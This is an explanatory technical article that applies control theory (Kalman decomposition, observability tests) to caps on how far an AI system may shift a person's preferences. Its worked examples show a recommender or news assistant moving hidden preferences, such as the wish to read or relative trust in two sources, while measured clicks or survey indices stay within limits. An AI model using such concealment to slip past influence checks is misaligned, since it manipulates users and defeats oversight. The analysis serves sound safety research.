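# Influence on a person's preferences that measurements cannot show

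## A person's preferences as a changing state, and a limit on moving it

An influence limit is a rule that lets an AI system change what a person wants up to some amount and forbids larger changes. Preferences change all the time through age, company, habit and argument. Software can change them too, as when a recommender system serves one kind of video for months and leaves the viewer wanting more of it. Few people would ban all such change, because some of it is intended and welcome, such as when a tutoring program makes a pupil fonder of mathematics.

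To apply the rule, a designer has to express a person's preferences as numbers, so that a change in them has a size, and then find out whether they have moved too far. The second step is harder because nobody can read another person's preferences directly. Platforms record clicks, watch time, ratings and survey answers, and a designer can enforce a limit only through records like these. If the AI system can change preferences in ways that don't affect the records, the measured change can stay within the limit while the actual change goes well past it. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has exact methods for finding out when this can happen.

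### The linear state model

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, provide a general vocabulary for the problem. Whatever the AI system produces, such as a recommendation, is the user's input u. A state update combines u with the user's internal state x to give the next state. A measurement equation links the state to the output y, the behaviour that the platform observes. In their example of a viewer who gets bored, the state is the viewer's attention span, which halves at each step and then increases by the quality of the recommended video. The output is watch time, which equals attention span multiplied by video quality.

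The simplest useful version is linear, meaning that effects add up and that doubling a cause doubles its effect:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Time is divided into steps, such as days, numbered by t. The preference state x(t) is a list of numbers that represents what the person wants and values at step t. Some decision researchers would dispute the model's assumption that such a list exists. The list u(t) contains the influences that the AI system exerts at that step. The list y(t) contains one number from each measurement channel, which is a regular source of data about the person, such as clicks or a weekly survey question.

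A, B and C are tables of fixed numbers. A describes how much of each preference persists to the next step without outside influence, and how strongly each preference raises or lowers the others. B describes how each kind of influence changes each preference. A row of zeros in B means that the system cannot change that preference directly, though it may still do so indirectly by changing other preferences that affect it through A. C describes how preferences affect recorded behaviour, and a column of zeros in C means that the preference has no direct effect on any measurement.

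A hypothetical viewer has two preferences: x₁, a taste for short videos, and x₂, a wish to read books. A recommender promotes short videos with strength u, and the platform records only clicks on short videos.

x₁(t+1) = 0.8 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = −0.3 x₁(t) + 0.9 x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

Without the recommender's influence, the taste for short videos keeps 80% of its strength from one step to the next, and the wish to read keeps 90%. Each unit of the taste also lowers the wish by 0.3 at each step. The recommender affects the taste directly and the wish only through the taste. Clicks depend on the taste but not on the wish.

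Control engineers already model recommender systems in nearly this form. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) treats the recommender as another member of a social network, with the position of the item it recommends as its "opinion". The result is the first equation above plus a constant term that depends on the users' starting opinions. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) extends the approach to several topics in continuous time, using a matrix to describe how changes of opinion on one topic affect opinions on others. Both papers deal with opinions, so applying their models to wants and values requires the further assumption that these behave in the same way.

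### Subtracting the baseline

Some change would have happened anyway, and a limit on total change would charge the recommender for the viewer's growing up. The natural remedy is to compare the person with a baseline: the course that the preference state would have taken under some comparison policy, for example with no AI system at all. (A policy, here and below, is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation.) Write w(t) for everything else that acts on the person, such as friends, work and the news, and mark baseline quantities with a bar. Then

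x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

x̄(t+1) = A x̄(t) + B ū(t) + w(t)

Subtract the second line from the first and w(t) drops out. What remains is the deviation e(t) = x(t) − x̄(t), the difference between the actual preference state and the baseline:

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B v(t), with e(0) = 0

z(t) = C e(t)

Here v = u − ū is the extra influence and z = y − ȳ is the difference it makes to the measurements. The matrices A, B and C are the same as before, so any result that follows from them about which states an input can move, or which states a measurement reveals, also holds for deviations. We don't need to know where the person started or what else was influencing them. The deviation is e(t) = B v(t−1) + A B v(t−2) + … + A^(t−1) B v(0), the sum of the effects of all past extra influence, each carried forward by A. If chance plays a part, the same equations hold for averages.

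This works only if the outside influences are the same in both courses. If a friend stops calling because the viewer is always watching videos, the model has to represent that loss as an effect of the system, not as part of w. The method also requires linearity. In the example of Dean and colleagues, the measurement is the product of video quality and attention span. The difference in watch time therefore depends on the baseline attention span as well as on the deviation, and the subtraction no longer gives an equation in e and v alone.

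"Without the system" also needs a careful definition, because a system that does nothing is a different baseline from having no system. In the model in *Optimal Control Synthesis*, the recommendation's effect depends on the gap between the recommended position and the user's own opinion, so setting the recommendation to zero pulls everybody toward zero. To model no influence, the recommendation must equal the opinion the user already holds. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* about robots and assistants that work alongside people. They count waiting as an action because passivity can change the person's state, for example by eroding trust.

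The baseline measurements ȳ never exist for the person in question, who lives through only one of the two courses. Somebody has to estimate them, for example from similar people who do not use the system.

### Changing preferences as a decision problem

Alignment research used a comparison of this kind before anyone proposed a budget for influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) noted that the usual methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and a reward function that scores every step. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates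 events. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions help determine the next θ.

In the first example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores exposure at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a believer. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, exposure counts as −100 at the first step and +100 at every later step, so it is the better plan from the third step on. The best policy is never to expose Bob if judged by his original preferences, and always to expose him if judged by his preferences as a believer. The mathematics doesn't determine which preferences should count. They call such cases normatively ambiguous.

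They also define a policy as influencing the person if the probability distribution over the whole course of θ differs from the one under a policy of constant inaction. They used these definitions to compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Often pays the system for changing the person, as with Bob |
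| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier evaluations, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in the starting preferences, or lead away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and some bad influence still pays |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with every policy that has any influence ruled out | Very conservative; in most of the examples only inaction is optimal |
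| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, with no regard for later ones | Less capable, and influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, remains |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible one; each must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

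A system that serves only a person's starting preferences can still have a reason to change them, which explains the entry for initial reward. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds that he dislikes the life. By following his first wishes, the assistant has changed what he wants.

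None of the eight was satisfactory. Each either allows influence that the person would have reason to object to, or is so cautious that the system is often no better than having none. Constrained real-time reward is the most relevant here because it amounts to an influence limit of zero. Its failure suggests allowing some influence but capping the amount.

Carroll and colleagues assumed that the reward functions and the way they change are known. This assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains difficult even with full knowledge of the person. It also means that the question of measurement never comes up, since in their model one can see directly whether θ has moved.

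### The bounded influence constraint

Kanwal and Tran (2026) introduced the cap in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a workshop on machine ethics at the AAAI-26 conference in January 2026. They hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that alignment should govern it. In their account, preferences come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The layers can conflict, as when someone who wants to support a family works so much that the family suffers. One preference state θ(t), which corresponds to x(t) above, includes all the layers. It evolves together with the outside world and the person's beliefs, and both the AI system's chosen actions and the way its designers have built the interaction influence it. In practice, they say, the preference state is hidden, and the system has to infer it from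 behaviour, feedback and language.

They then propose several constraints that a policy must satisfy while it serves the person's well-being. Bounded Influence is the one that matters here. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the average preference state at time t under the policy in use and the average preference state at the same time under a baseline policy. The constraint has two parts:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ cumulative budget

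Δ(t) ≤ δ, for every t

The baseline need not be inaction; the paper suggests that for an educational system, the right comparison may be a human tutor. The paper is presented as a sketch and leaves open the choice of distance measure, budget, bound δ and baseline. In the linear model with ordinary distance, Δ(t) is the length of the average deviation, ‖e(t)‖.

Kanwal and Tran introduce the second part as a limit on the speed of change and describe δ as the largest permitted shift in a single step. As written, the constraint limits the size of the deviation from the baseline at each moment, because Δ(t) compares two courses at the same moment, not one moment with the next. With δ = 1, a deviation may jump from +1 to −1 overnight, a change of two units, because it is within one unit of the baseline on both days. A deviation that grows by 0.1 a day breaks the rule on the eleventh day. The bound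 limits speed only in that the deviation cannot change by more than 2δ in one step.

A designer who wants a speed limit has to add one explicitly, for example ‖e(t+1) − e(t)‖ ≤ r. In the linear model, the change over a step equals (A − I) e(t) + B v(t), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. The first term is how the deviation develops by itself, including how it fades. A strict cap on the whole change could therefore count a person's quick return to the baseline as a violation. Capping B v(t) alone would limit only the new push.

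The cumulative part of the limit counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. A push of one unit that fades by a tenth at each step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 10. A change that never fades adds its full size at every step, so over a long enough horizon it exceeds any fixed limit, even if the change was small or welcome. This may be desirable in a limit on manipulation, but it is awkward for a tutor, whose purpose is to produce lasting change.

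If a policy pushes half of its users far toward thrift and the other half equally far toward spending, the average preference state equals the baseline and Δ(t) is zero. The test that Carroll and colleagues use compares whole distributions and would detect the split. A limit meant to protect each person would have to apply to that person's own deviation, or at least to the average size of deviations, instead of the distance between two averages.

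### From preferences to what they produce

These faults can be repaired on paper, but the problem of how to compute Δ(t) remains. Where preference states are not directly observable, Kanwal and Tran allow a comparison of the distributions of actions that those states produce in a fixed decision context. They also say that preference states are hidden in practice, so this fallback would ordinarily be used. The limit would then apply to measurements rather than to the preference states themselves.

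In linear terms, the designer wanted ‖e(t)‖ ≤ δ and now checks ‖C e(t)‖ ≤ δ. A small deviation guarantees a small difference in the measurements, up to a factor that depends on C, but the converse holds only if C turns every large deviation into a large difference. C need not do so when a person's preferences outnumber the channels.

For the invented viewer, suppose the baseline is no push, the recommender pushes with a constant v = 0.2, and δ = 1. The taste for short videos approaches one unit above its baseline. Clicks rise by the same amount, so the measured limit holds at every step. Meanwhile, the wish to read falls toward three units below its baseline, so the true distance approaches 3.16, more than three times the limit. If the recommender then stops pushing, clicks recover first. Ten steps later, they are 0.11 above their baseline, while the wish to read is still 1.77 below its own.

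Someone who knew A and B exactly could use the record of clicks to work out the pushes, and from those the lost interest in books. The measured distance doesn't include this calculation. But even this calculation would fail if the recommender had a second way of acting that lowered the wish to read without changing the taste for short videos, because the clicks would be the same whether or not the system used it.

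The same gap can exist without linear equations. A fixed decision context is one particular choice, such as which of two films to watch tonight. People who differ greatly in how much they value their friends or their savings may choose between the films in the same way. Observing more contexts narrows the gap. Observing for longer also narrows it, because A can carry a hidden change into a preference that the measurements reveal. For a linear model, control theory can determine exactly how much the gap narrows by splitting the state into four parts, according to whether the input affects each part and whether the measurements reveal it.

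### Two literatures

This split is the Kalman decomposition, a standard tool in control theory. Current work, such as *Quiver Semistability and Structured Kalman Decompositions for Networked Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026), continues to extend it, but no published work appears to have applied it to an AI system's influence on preferences. The argument combines exact results from research on engineered systems, about what inputs can change and what can be inferred from outputs, with proposals from alignment research to limit influence on a state that nobody sees.

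Two papers study closely related problems, but neither considers an AI system whose influence is limited. *Controllability of the Voter Model* (2019) applies the control theory concepts of reachable and unobservable states to a linear model of how voters adopt one another's opinions. *Cluster Prediction for Opinion Dynamics from Partial Observations* (2020) proves that, in one linear model of opinion, an observer cannot work out the opinions of unobserved people if more than one person is unobserved.

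*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) contains the closest recent result in alignment research, though it uses no control theory. In it, Biechy, Li and colleagues ask whether an observer who sees only a user's actions can tell if the user perceives outcomes with a bias. The user chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. A biased user registers a real success as a success with probability p, and a failure as a success with probability q. To this user, an option with true success rate μ looks like one with rate pμ + q(1 − μ). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, options that succeed 50% and 90% of the time look like options that succeed 45% and 73% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really do succeed 45% and 73% of the time, and who has the same starting beliefs and way of choosing, produces the same pattern of actions, so the observer cannot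 tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can expose some biases by intervening. If the observer forces a run of failures, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and stays with it. The proof covers biases that depend on what the user already believes. The test can fail against a fixed bias, since it yields no information when q = 0. Their model hides a distortion of perception and includes no AI system influencing the user, so the result addresses only the half of the problem with influence limits that concerns what behaviour can reveal.

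## Finding the changes that a measurement can never show

For a linear model, one calculation finds every change in preferences that an AI system can cause, and another finds every change that never affects the records. An influence limit can miss any change that appears in both results.

Engineers developed these calculations for machines. Around 1960, many of them described a machine only by how its outputs responded to its inputs, and they judged some unstable designs to be stable. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, and Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, traced such mistakes to internal motions that these descriptions leave out. Both presented their work at a symposium in November 1962. Kalman had already announced the split into four parts in a paper that year, *Canonical Structure of Linear Dynamical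 Systems*, and he credited Gilbert's earlier results as instrumental in establishing it. Gilbert's proof covers systems whose internal motions all fade or grow at different rates, while Kalman's theorem has no such restriction. Both write "controllable" where many newer texts write "reachable".

### What the system can move

For a person who starts on the baseline, the deviation is the sum of all past pushes, each carried forward by A. After one step it is therefore a combination of the columns of B. After two steps the columns of AB are available as well, and each further step adds another power of A. The combinations of all the columns of

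B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B

form the reachable subspace, where n is the number of preferences in the model. (A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart through zero.) The list can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones, a fact known as the Cayley–Hamilton theorem.

For the viewer with a taste for short videos and a wish to read, B is (1, 0) and AB is (0.8, −0.3). These vectors do not lie on the same line, so they span the plane. The recommender can therefore lower the wish to read and leave the taste for videos unchanged. A push of 1 raises the taste by one unit. By the next step, 0.8 of that increase remains and the wish to read has fallen by 0.3. A push of −0.8 then cancels the remaining increase in taste but does not restore the wish to read.

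The calculation does not account for effort, so a direction counts as reachable even if moving a person along it would take enormous pushes. The system may also be unable to keep the person there afterwards.

### What the records never show

Now suppose that the extra influence stops and leaves a deviation e. From then on, the differences in the measurements are C e, then CA e, then CA² e, and so on. If all of these are zero, e is unobservable. The test again needs only n entries:

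C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

The deviations that every one of these matrices sends to zero form the unobservable subspace.

For the viewer, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.8, 0), which is a multiple of C. Waiting another step therefore adds no information, and any change in the wish to read stays hidden as long as the taste for videos is at its baseline. If the wish to read also lowered the taste for videos by 0.1 per unit, CA would be (0.8, −0.1). A lost wish to read would then raise clicks one step later, and every direction would be observable.

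### The overlap and the four parts

To find the overlap, place the columns of B, AB and the rest side by side in a matrix R, and stack C, CA and the rest in a matrix O. Every reachable deviation has the form R a for some list of numbers a. It is also unobservable if O R a = 0. The number of independent hidden directions that the system can reach is

rank(R) − rank(O R)

where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The viewer's R has rank 2 and O R has rank 1, so there is one such direction, the wish to read.

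The overlap is also the starting point for rewriting the whole state in four parts. Lall, in *Kalman canonical form*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, builds the new coordinates in four steps:

1. Choose independent directions that span the overlap.
2. Add directions until the set spans everything reachable.
3. Add to the overlap's own directions until they span everything unobservable.
4. Add whatever is still missing to span all preference states.

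We make these directions the columns of a matrix T, group by group, and write the deviation as e = T(e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄). The matrices A, B and C then take the form below. Each row shows what determines one quantity.

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next e₁ | A₁₁ | A₁₂ | A₁₃ | A₁₄ | B₁ |
| Next e₂ | 0 | A₂₂ | 0 | A₂₄ | B₂ |
| Next e₃ | 0 | 0 | A₃₃ | A₃₄ | 0 |
| Next e₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | A₄₄ | 0 |
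| Measured z | 0 | C₂ | 0 | C₄ | 0 |

The first four columns of the first four rows are the new version of A, the last column contains the new B, and the bottom row contains the new C. The zeros follow from two facts. A reachable deviation stays reachable as it develops, because A times AᵏB is Aᵏ⁺¹B, which is also on the list. An unobservable deviation stays unobservable, because all the measurements it produces, now and later, are zero.

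Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, a textbook chapter, describes the parts in plain words, by whether the input affects them and whether the output shows them. For an influence limit they have these meanings:

| Part | Can the AI system move it? | Do the records show it? | Meaning for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Yes | No | Influence can escape the limit here |
| e₂ | Yes | Yes | A deviation changes some measurement once pushing stops |
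| e₃ | No | No | The system causes no deviation here |
| e₄ | No | Yes | The system causes no deviation here, but outside changes appear in the records |

The deviation starts at zero, and nothing the system does affects e₃ or e₄, so both remain zero for ever. A person may well have hidden preferences that no action of the system can affect. These are no concern of a limit on the system's influence. What is left is

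e₁(t+1) = A₁₁ e₁(t) + A₁₂ e₂(t) + B₁ v(t)

e₂(t+1) = A₂₂ e₂(t) + B₂ v(t)

z(t) = C₂ e₂(t)

The part e₄ still matters when estimating the baseline. In Gilbert's analysis, it adds to the output a disturbance that the input did not cause. Subtracting the true baseline removes the disturbance, but subtracting a poor estimate leaves some of it, which an auditor could mistake for the system's influence.

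Kalman proved that the number of variables in each part is the same whichever coordinates designers choose. The overlap doesn't depend on that choice either, so two analysts who use the same A, B and C will find the same hidden directions.

### Two news sources

A person reads news from two sources, P and Q, through an AI assistant. Once a week, a survey produces an index equal to the person's trust in P plus their trust in Q. Let p and q be the deviations of the two trusts from their baselines. Each fades by a factor of 0.9 a week, and the assistant can nudge each up or down by at most 0.1 a week:

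p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + v_P(t)

q(t+1) = 0.9 q(t) + v_Q(t)

z(t) = p(t) + q(t)

In this example B is the identity matrix, so the assistant can reach every combination of p and q. The measurement matrix C is (1, 1), and CA is (0.9, 0.9), a multiple of C. A deviation is therefore unobservable when p + q = 0, such as one unit more trust in P and one unit less in Q. The assistant can reach all of these deviations, so the overlap between reachable and unobservable deviations is the whole line through the origin and (1, −1).

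The Kalman coordinates are the difference d = p − q and the sum s = p + q:

d(t+1) = 0.9 d(t) + v_P(t) − v_Q(t)

s(t+1) = 0.9 s(t) + v_P(t) + v_Q(t)

z(t) = s(t)

The difference is e₁ and the sum is e₂, while e₃ and e₄ are empty. Neither coordinate affects the other. If the assistant nudges P up by 0.1 and Q down by 0.1 every week, the sum never changes:

| Week | Trust in P | Trust in Q | Index | Distance from baseline |
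|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | +0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 12 | +0.72 | −0.72 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 26 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 52 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.41 |

The trusts settle at +1 and −1, where each week's nudge exactly replaces what fades. A designer who meant to allow a distance of up to 1 no longer has that guarantee by week 12, and the index doesn't show the change. If the assistant had used nudges of the same size to raise both trusts, the index would have passed 0.5 in the third week.

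Stricter enforcement makes no difference here. With nudges of at most 0.1, neither trust can move more than one unit from its baseline, so the distance cannot exceed 1.41 even if nobody checks the index. Even if the index must not move at all, the distance can still come as close to 1.41 as before.

The example depends on the two trusts fading at the same rate. If they faded at different rates, CA would not be a multiple of C, and later surveys would give information that the first one did not.

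The overlap depends on what the assistant can do as well as on what the survey measures. Suppose the assistant can only raise or lower both trusts together, for example by praising or criticising the press in general. Then B has a single column, (1, 1), and the reachable subspace is the line p = q. The difference is now unreachable as well as unobservable, so it moves from e₁ to e₃ and the overlap disappears. Gilbert gives an engineering counterpart in which two identical systems receive the same input. The input moves both systems, but the difference between them fades at its own rate regardless of the input. In this version of the news example, the index is a perfect basis for a limit, because the distance from the baseline is always the index's deviation divided by 1.41.

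Suppose instead that the assistant has a fixed number of slots, so that an extra story from P always displaces one from Q, and that each swap raises trust in P as much as it lowers trust in Q. B is then the single column (1, −1). The assistant can change only the difference between the two levels of trust, and the survey records only their sum, so the index may move with events in the news but never because of the assistant. Limiting the index would therefore give no protection, even though the survey and its wording are the same as before.

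### Why no threshold is strict enough

The example is a case of a general argument, which has four premises:

1. The deviation starts at zero and follows e(t+1) = A e(t) + B v(t). The measured deviation is z(t) = C e(t).
2. The limit depends on the measurements alone. The system breaks it only if the size of z(t) exceeds a threshold ε at some time.
3. Some influence v\* changes the preference state without ever changing a measurement. That is, B v\* is not zero, but CB v\*, CAB v\*, CA²B v\* and so on all are.
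4. No other rule or physical constraint caps the size of the system's pushes.

So for any threshold ε, even zero, and any distance M, the system can move the person further than M from the baseline without breaking the limit.

To prove this, suppose the system applies the push k v\* once and then stops. The deviation after one step is k B v\*, whose size exceeds M if k is large enough. The measured deviation t steps after the push is k CAᵗ⁻¹B v\*, which is zero by premise 3. The proof does not depend on the threshold, so lowering it cannot reveal the push.

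Premise 4 is false for the news assistant, which can nudge by no more than 0.1. Its hidden influence can't exceed 1.41, but only because nudges are capped and the difference in trust fades. If that difference never faded, the same weekly nudges would move the person 0.14 further from the baseline each week, for a total of 7.35 after a year, with the index still at zero.

Premise 3 needs the most careful checking, because it requires more than an overlap between the two subspaces. In Kalman coordinates, it requires a push v that changes the hidden part directly (B₁v ≠ 0) and leaves the visible part unchanged (B₂v = 0). The news assistant has such a push, (1, −1), but the viewer's recommender does not. The recommender can change the wish to read only by changing the taste for videos (the entry A₁₂ in the table), and clicks reveal the change in taste while it lasts.

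A threshold on the viewer's clicks therefore gives some protection. If the taste for videos stays within ε of its baseline, it lowers the wish to read by at most 0.3ε per step. The wish to read also recovers a tenth of its own deviation at each step, so it can fall by no more than 3ε. A designer who wants to keep the loss of interest in reading below one unit could set the click threshold at one third. However, the factor of 3 comes from the model and could not have been found from the click data. It also depends on the wish to read recovering by itself. Without that recovery, holding the taste at ε above its baseline would lower the wish to read by another 0.3ε at every step, and the total loss would eventually exceed any bound.

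Even without a direct push, an overlap lets the system hide a change from any audit that starts late. The system can bring the person into the hidden direction within n steps and then stop, after which every measurement is at its baseline. Pushes of 1 and then −0.8 do this to the viewer, with clicks one unit too high for a single step. Anyone who starts checking after that finds clicks at their baseline, while the wish to read is still below its baseline. Larger pushes in the same proportion leave a larger hidden loss.

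### Why the channel's own data cannot reveal the hidden part

Kalman proved that a designer cannot discover the hidden part by varying the pushes, recording the index, and fitting a model to the results. His experiment starts with a system at rest, applies a short, sharp push to each input in turn, and records every output. In discrete time the responses are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. In the coordinates above these become C₂B₂, C₂A₂₂B₂, C₂A₂₂²B₂ and so on, none of which contain e₁. Since the response to any other series of pushes is a sum of these, no other series can reveal more. The data determine only the part that is both reachable and observable, up to a choice of coordinates.

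For the news assistant, the experimenter would arrive at the equation

z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + v_P(t) + v_Q(t)

This equation describes a person with a single attitude, general trust in the news, that fades by a tenth each week and that either kind of nudge can raise. It predicts the index perfectly, whatever the assistant does. Someone who prefers the simplest model that fits the data will choose it and will find no reason to reconsider in further years of surveys.

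Countless larger models fit equally well but give different distances from the baseline, which is what matters for the limit. Suppose that the assistant pushes trust in P up and trust in Q down for a year, as in the table. If the difference in trust fades by a tenth each week, the person ends up 1.41 from the baseline. If it fades by half each week, the distance is 0.28, and if it never fades, 7.35. The index is the same in all three cases. Lall gives an example in which one input drives two variables and the unmeasured one grows at twice the rate of the measured one, so even runaway growth can have no effect on the output.

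Kalman illustrates the same problem as the assistant with a fixed number of slots, using a simple circuit. A voltage source feeds a network of resistors, plus an inductor and a capacitor whose values are matched to the resistors. One combination of the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge responds to the voltage but doesn't affect the current into the network, while another affects the current but doesn't respond to the voltage. If the circuit starts at rest, the current is proportional to the voltage, so someone who measures only these two would take the network for a plain resistor.

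The problem also arises outside linear equations. Kalman pointed to a theorem that E. F. Moore published in 1956 about machines with finitely many internal states. If inputs can take a machine from any of its states to any other, then among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from it, exactly one has the fewest states. Kalman regarded his result and Moore's as the same abstract fact in two mathematical settings.

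Kalman showed that the smallest model that reproduces a channel's data is always completely reachable and completely observable, and *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) adds that it is unique apart from the choice of coordinates. If a designer fits such a model to the index and then applies the overlap test, the test will find no hidden reachable directions, whether or not the person has any. The test is therefore informative only if knowledge of the hidden preferences comes from another source, such as a separate question about P, an experiment on other people, or a psychological theory.

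Someone with such knowledge could calculate the difference in trust week by week from a log of the assistant's nudges alone. The index would add no information. An error in the assumed fading rate would make the calculated difference wrong, and no survey result could be used to correct it.

A hidden change may still become visible when it grows large, because the linear model eventually fails. Kalman describes an analogue computer with an unstable component that its output does not show. Electrical noise disturbs the component, and the disturbance grows unnoticed until it exceeds the range in which the circuits behave linearly. The computer then stops working. Gilbert likewise warns that large hidden variables can activate couplings that the model neglects or cause physical damage. A reader whose trust in Q has collapsed may cancel a subscription, which may be the first visible sign of a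 change that began a year earlier.

### Assumptions behind the result

Linearity is the strongest assumption, and dropping it can shrink or enlarge the hidden part. Suppose both trusts start at 5 and the index is their product instead of their sum. Moving the person to 6 and 4 lowers the index from 25 to 24, but a linear approximation around the baseline predicts no change, so this shift would wrongly count as hidden. The opposite error occurs when the answer scale stops at 10. Once someone has given the top answer, further increases in trust don't change the record, but they would count as visible under a linear model.

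The matrices also have to stay fixed, but they can change when a scandal alters how people react to a source or when a survey firm rewords its questions. Kalman notes that when the matrices vary with time, the number of variables in each of the four parts may vary as well. A change that was hidden in last year's survey can therefore appear in this year's, or the reverse.

Even with a fixed person and question, the survey's timing can create a hidden direction. Kalman proved that sampling a system at intervals can destroy observability when the interval matches one of the system's rhythms. For example, two interests might follow a four-day cycle in which each day's level of one becomes the next day's level of the other, with the sign flipped in one of the two transfers. A daily question about one interest reveals both within two days. The same question asked every fourth day never reveals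 the other interest, because it always falls at the same point in the cycle. The matrices A and C in the test therefore have to describe the interval at which the measurements are taken.

Finally, the calculation treats A, B and C as exactly known. The standard rank test, as *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* explains, gives a yes or no answer, and a small error can reverse it. If trust in Q fades by a factor of 0.89 instead of 0.90, the difference in trust counts as observable under the test, although its effect on the index may be too small to detect among the errors of a real survey. Gilbert excluded equal rates from most of his paper because he considered unequal rates a good enough approximation for nearly all practical systems.

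The viewer's hidden direction is less fragile because it doesn't depend on two numbers being equal. It exists because the wish to read affects neither the clicks nor the taste for videos, and it stays hidden however the other entries of A change. To check for such a direction, a designer needs to know which preferences affect which others and which affect the records, but not how strongly.

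## Testing the limit when influence continues and measurements are noisy

The calculation of hidden directions assumes that an AI system causes a deviation and then stops influencing the person. An assistant in daily use keeps influencing the person, and its later influence can cancel the effects that earlier influence would have had on the measurements. A set of measurements can therefore pass the ordinary observability test and still fail to show a change of any size.

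### Two trusts that fade at different rates

Suppose that the reader of two news sources still keeps 90% of any deviation in trust in P from one week to the next, but only 50% of any deviation in trust in Q:

p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + v_P(t)

q(t+1) = 0.5 q(t) + v_Q(t)

z(t) = p(t) + q(t)

C is (1, 1) and CA is (0.9, 0.5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the observability matrix has full rank and every direction is observable. If the assistant shifts the reader once by (+1, −1) and then stops, the index stays at its baseline that week, then sits 0.4, 0.56 and 0.60 above it over the next three weeks. The index rises because the loss of trust in Q fades faster than the gain in trust in P.

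But the assistant could keep influencing the reader after the shift. If it raises trust in P by 0.1 and lowers trust in Q by 0.5 every week, it replaces what fades, so the reader stays at (+1, −1) and the index stays at its baseline. The assistant could also push trust in Q further from its baseline each week by 0.4 times the current deviation. Trust in Q would then also keep 90% of its deviation each week, and the reader would behave like the one with equal fading rates, whose index never moved.

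Unequal fading makes concealment harder. With nudges of at most 0.1 a week, the assistant cannot hold trust in Q more than 0.2 below its baseline. A change that never affects the index can reach a distance of only 0.28, compared with 1.41 when both trusts faded by a tenth. This distance has no bound if the nudges are not capped.

### Strong observability and left invertibility

Researchers who protect power grids and water networks from attackers have worked out when an input can go undetected in this way. Their conditions depend only on A, B and C, so they apply whether or not anyone is trying to hide the input.

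A subspace is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some input keeps the state in it. For the assistant, the line p + q = 0 is controlled invariant, and the index is zero everywhere on it. Eising and Trentelman (2020), in *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems*, call the largest controlled invariant subspace on which the index is zero the weakly unobservable subspace. To find it, start with all states e for which C e = 0, discard those that no input can keep in the set, and repeat until there are none left to discard. This takes at most n rounds.

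A system is strongly observable if this subspace contains only zero, which means that no nonzero deviation can keep the measurements at zero, whatever influence accompanies it. Eising and Trentelman give an equivalent condition, which is that the system must pass the ordinary observability test under every feedback rule that sets the pushes in proportion to the current state. The reader fails the test under one such rule, which pushes Q by 0.4 times its deviation.

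Left invertibility, a less demanding condition, holds if different influences starting from the same state always produce different measurements. In the linear model, this means that when the state starts at the baseline, only zero influence leaves every measurement unchanged. An auditor who knows the true baseline and measures from the system's first day needs only left invertibility. An auditor who starts later needs strong observability, because the state may already have deviated from the baseline.

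A single matrix serves to check both properties. In the simplest kind of hidden course, everything is multiplied by the same number s at each step, so that e(t) = sᵗx and v(t) = sᵗg. (This s has nothing to do with the sum of the two trusts.) Substituting these into the model gives (sI − A)x − Bg = 0 and Cx = 0. A non-zero solution exists only if the matrix

M(s) = [ sI − A, −B ; C, 0 ]

lacks full column rank, which means that its columns are not independent. The semicolon starts a new row of blocks. Complex values of s count as well, because they describe deviations that oscillate. The table assumes that the columns of B are independent, so that no kind of influence merely duplicates others.

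| Column rank of M(s) | Property | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full for every complex s | Strong observability | Nothing |
| Full except at certain values of s | Left invertibility only | A deviation that exists when the audit starts |
| Full for no s | Neither | Changes that the system causes from the baseline onward |

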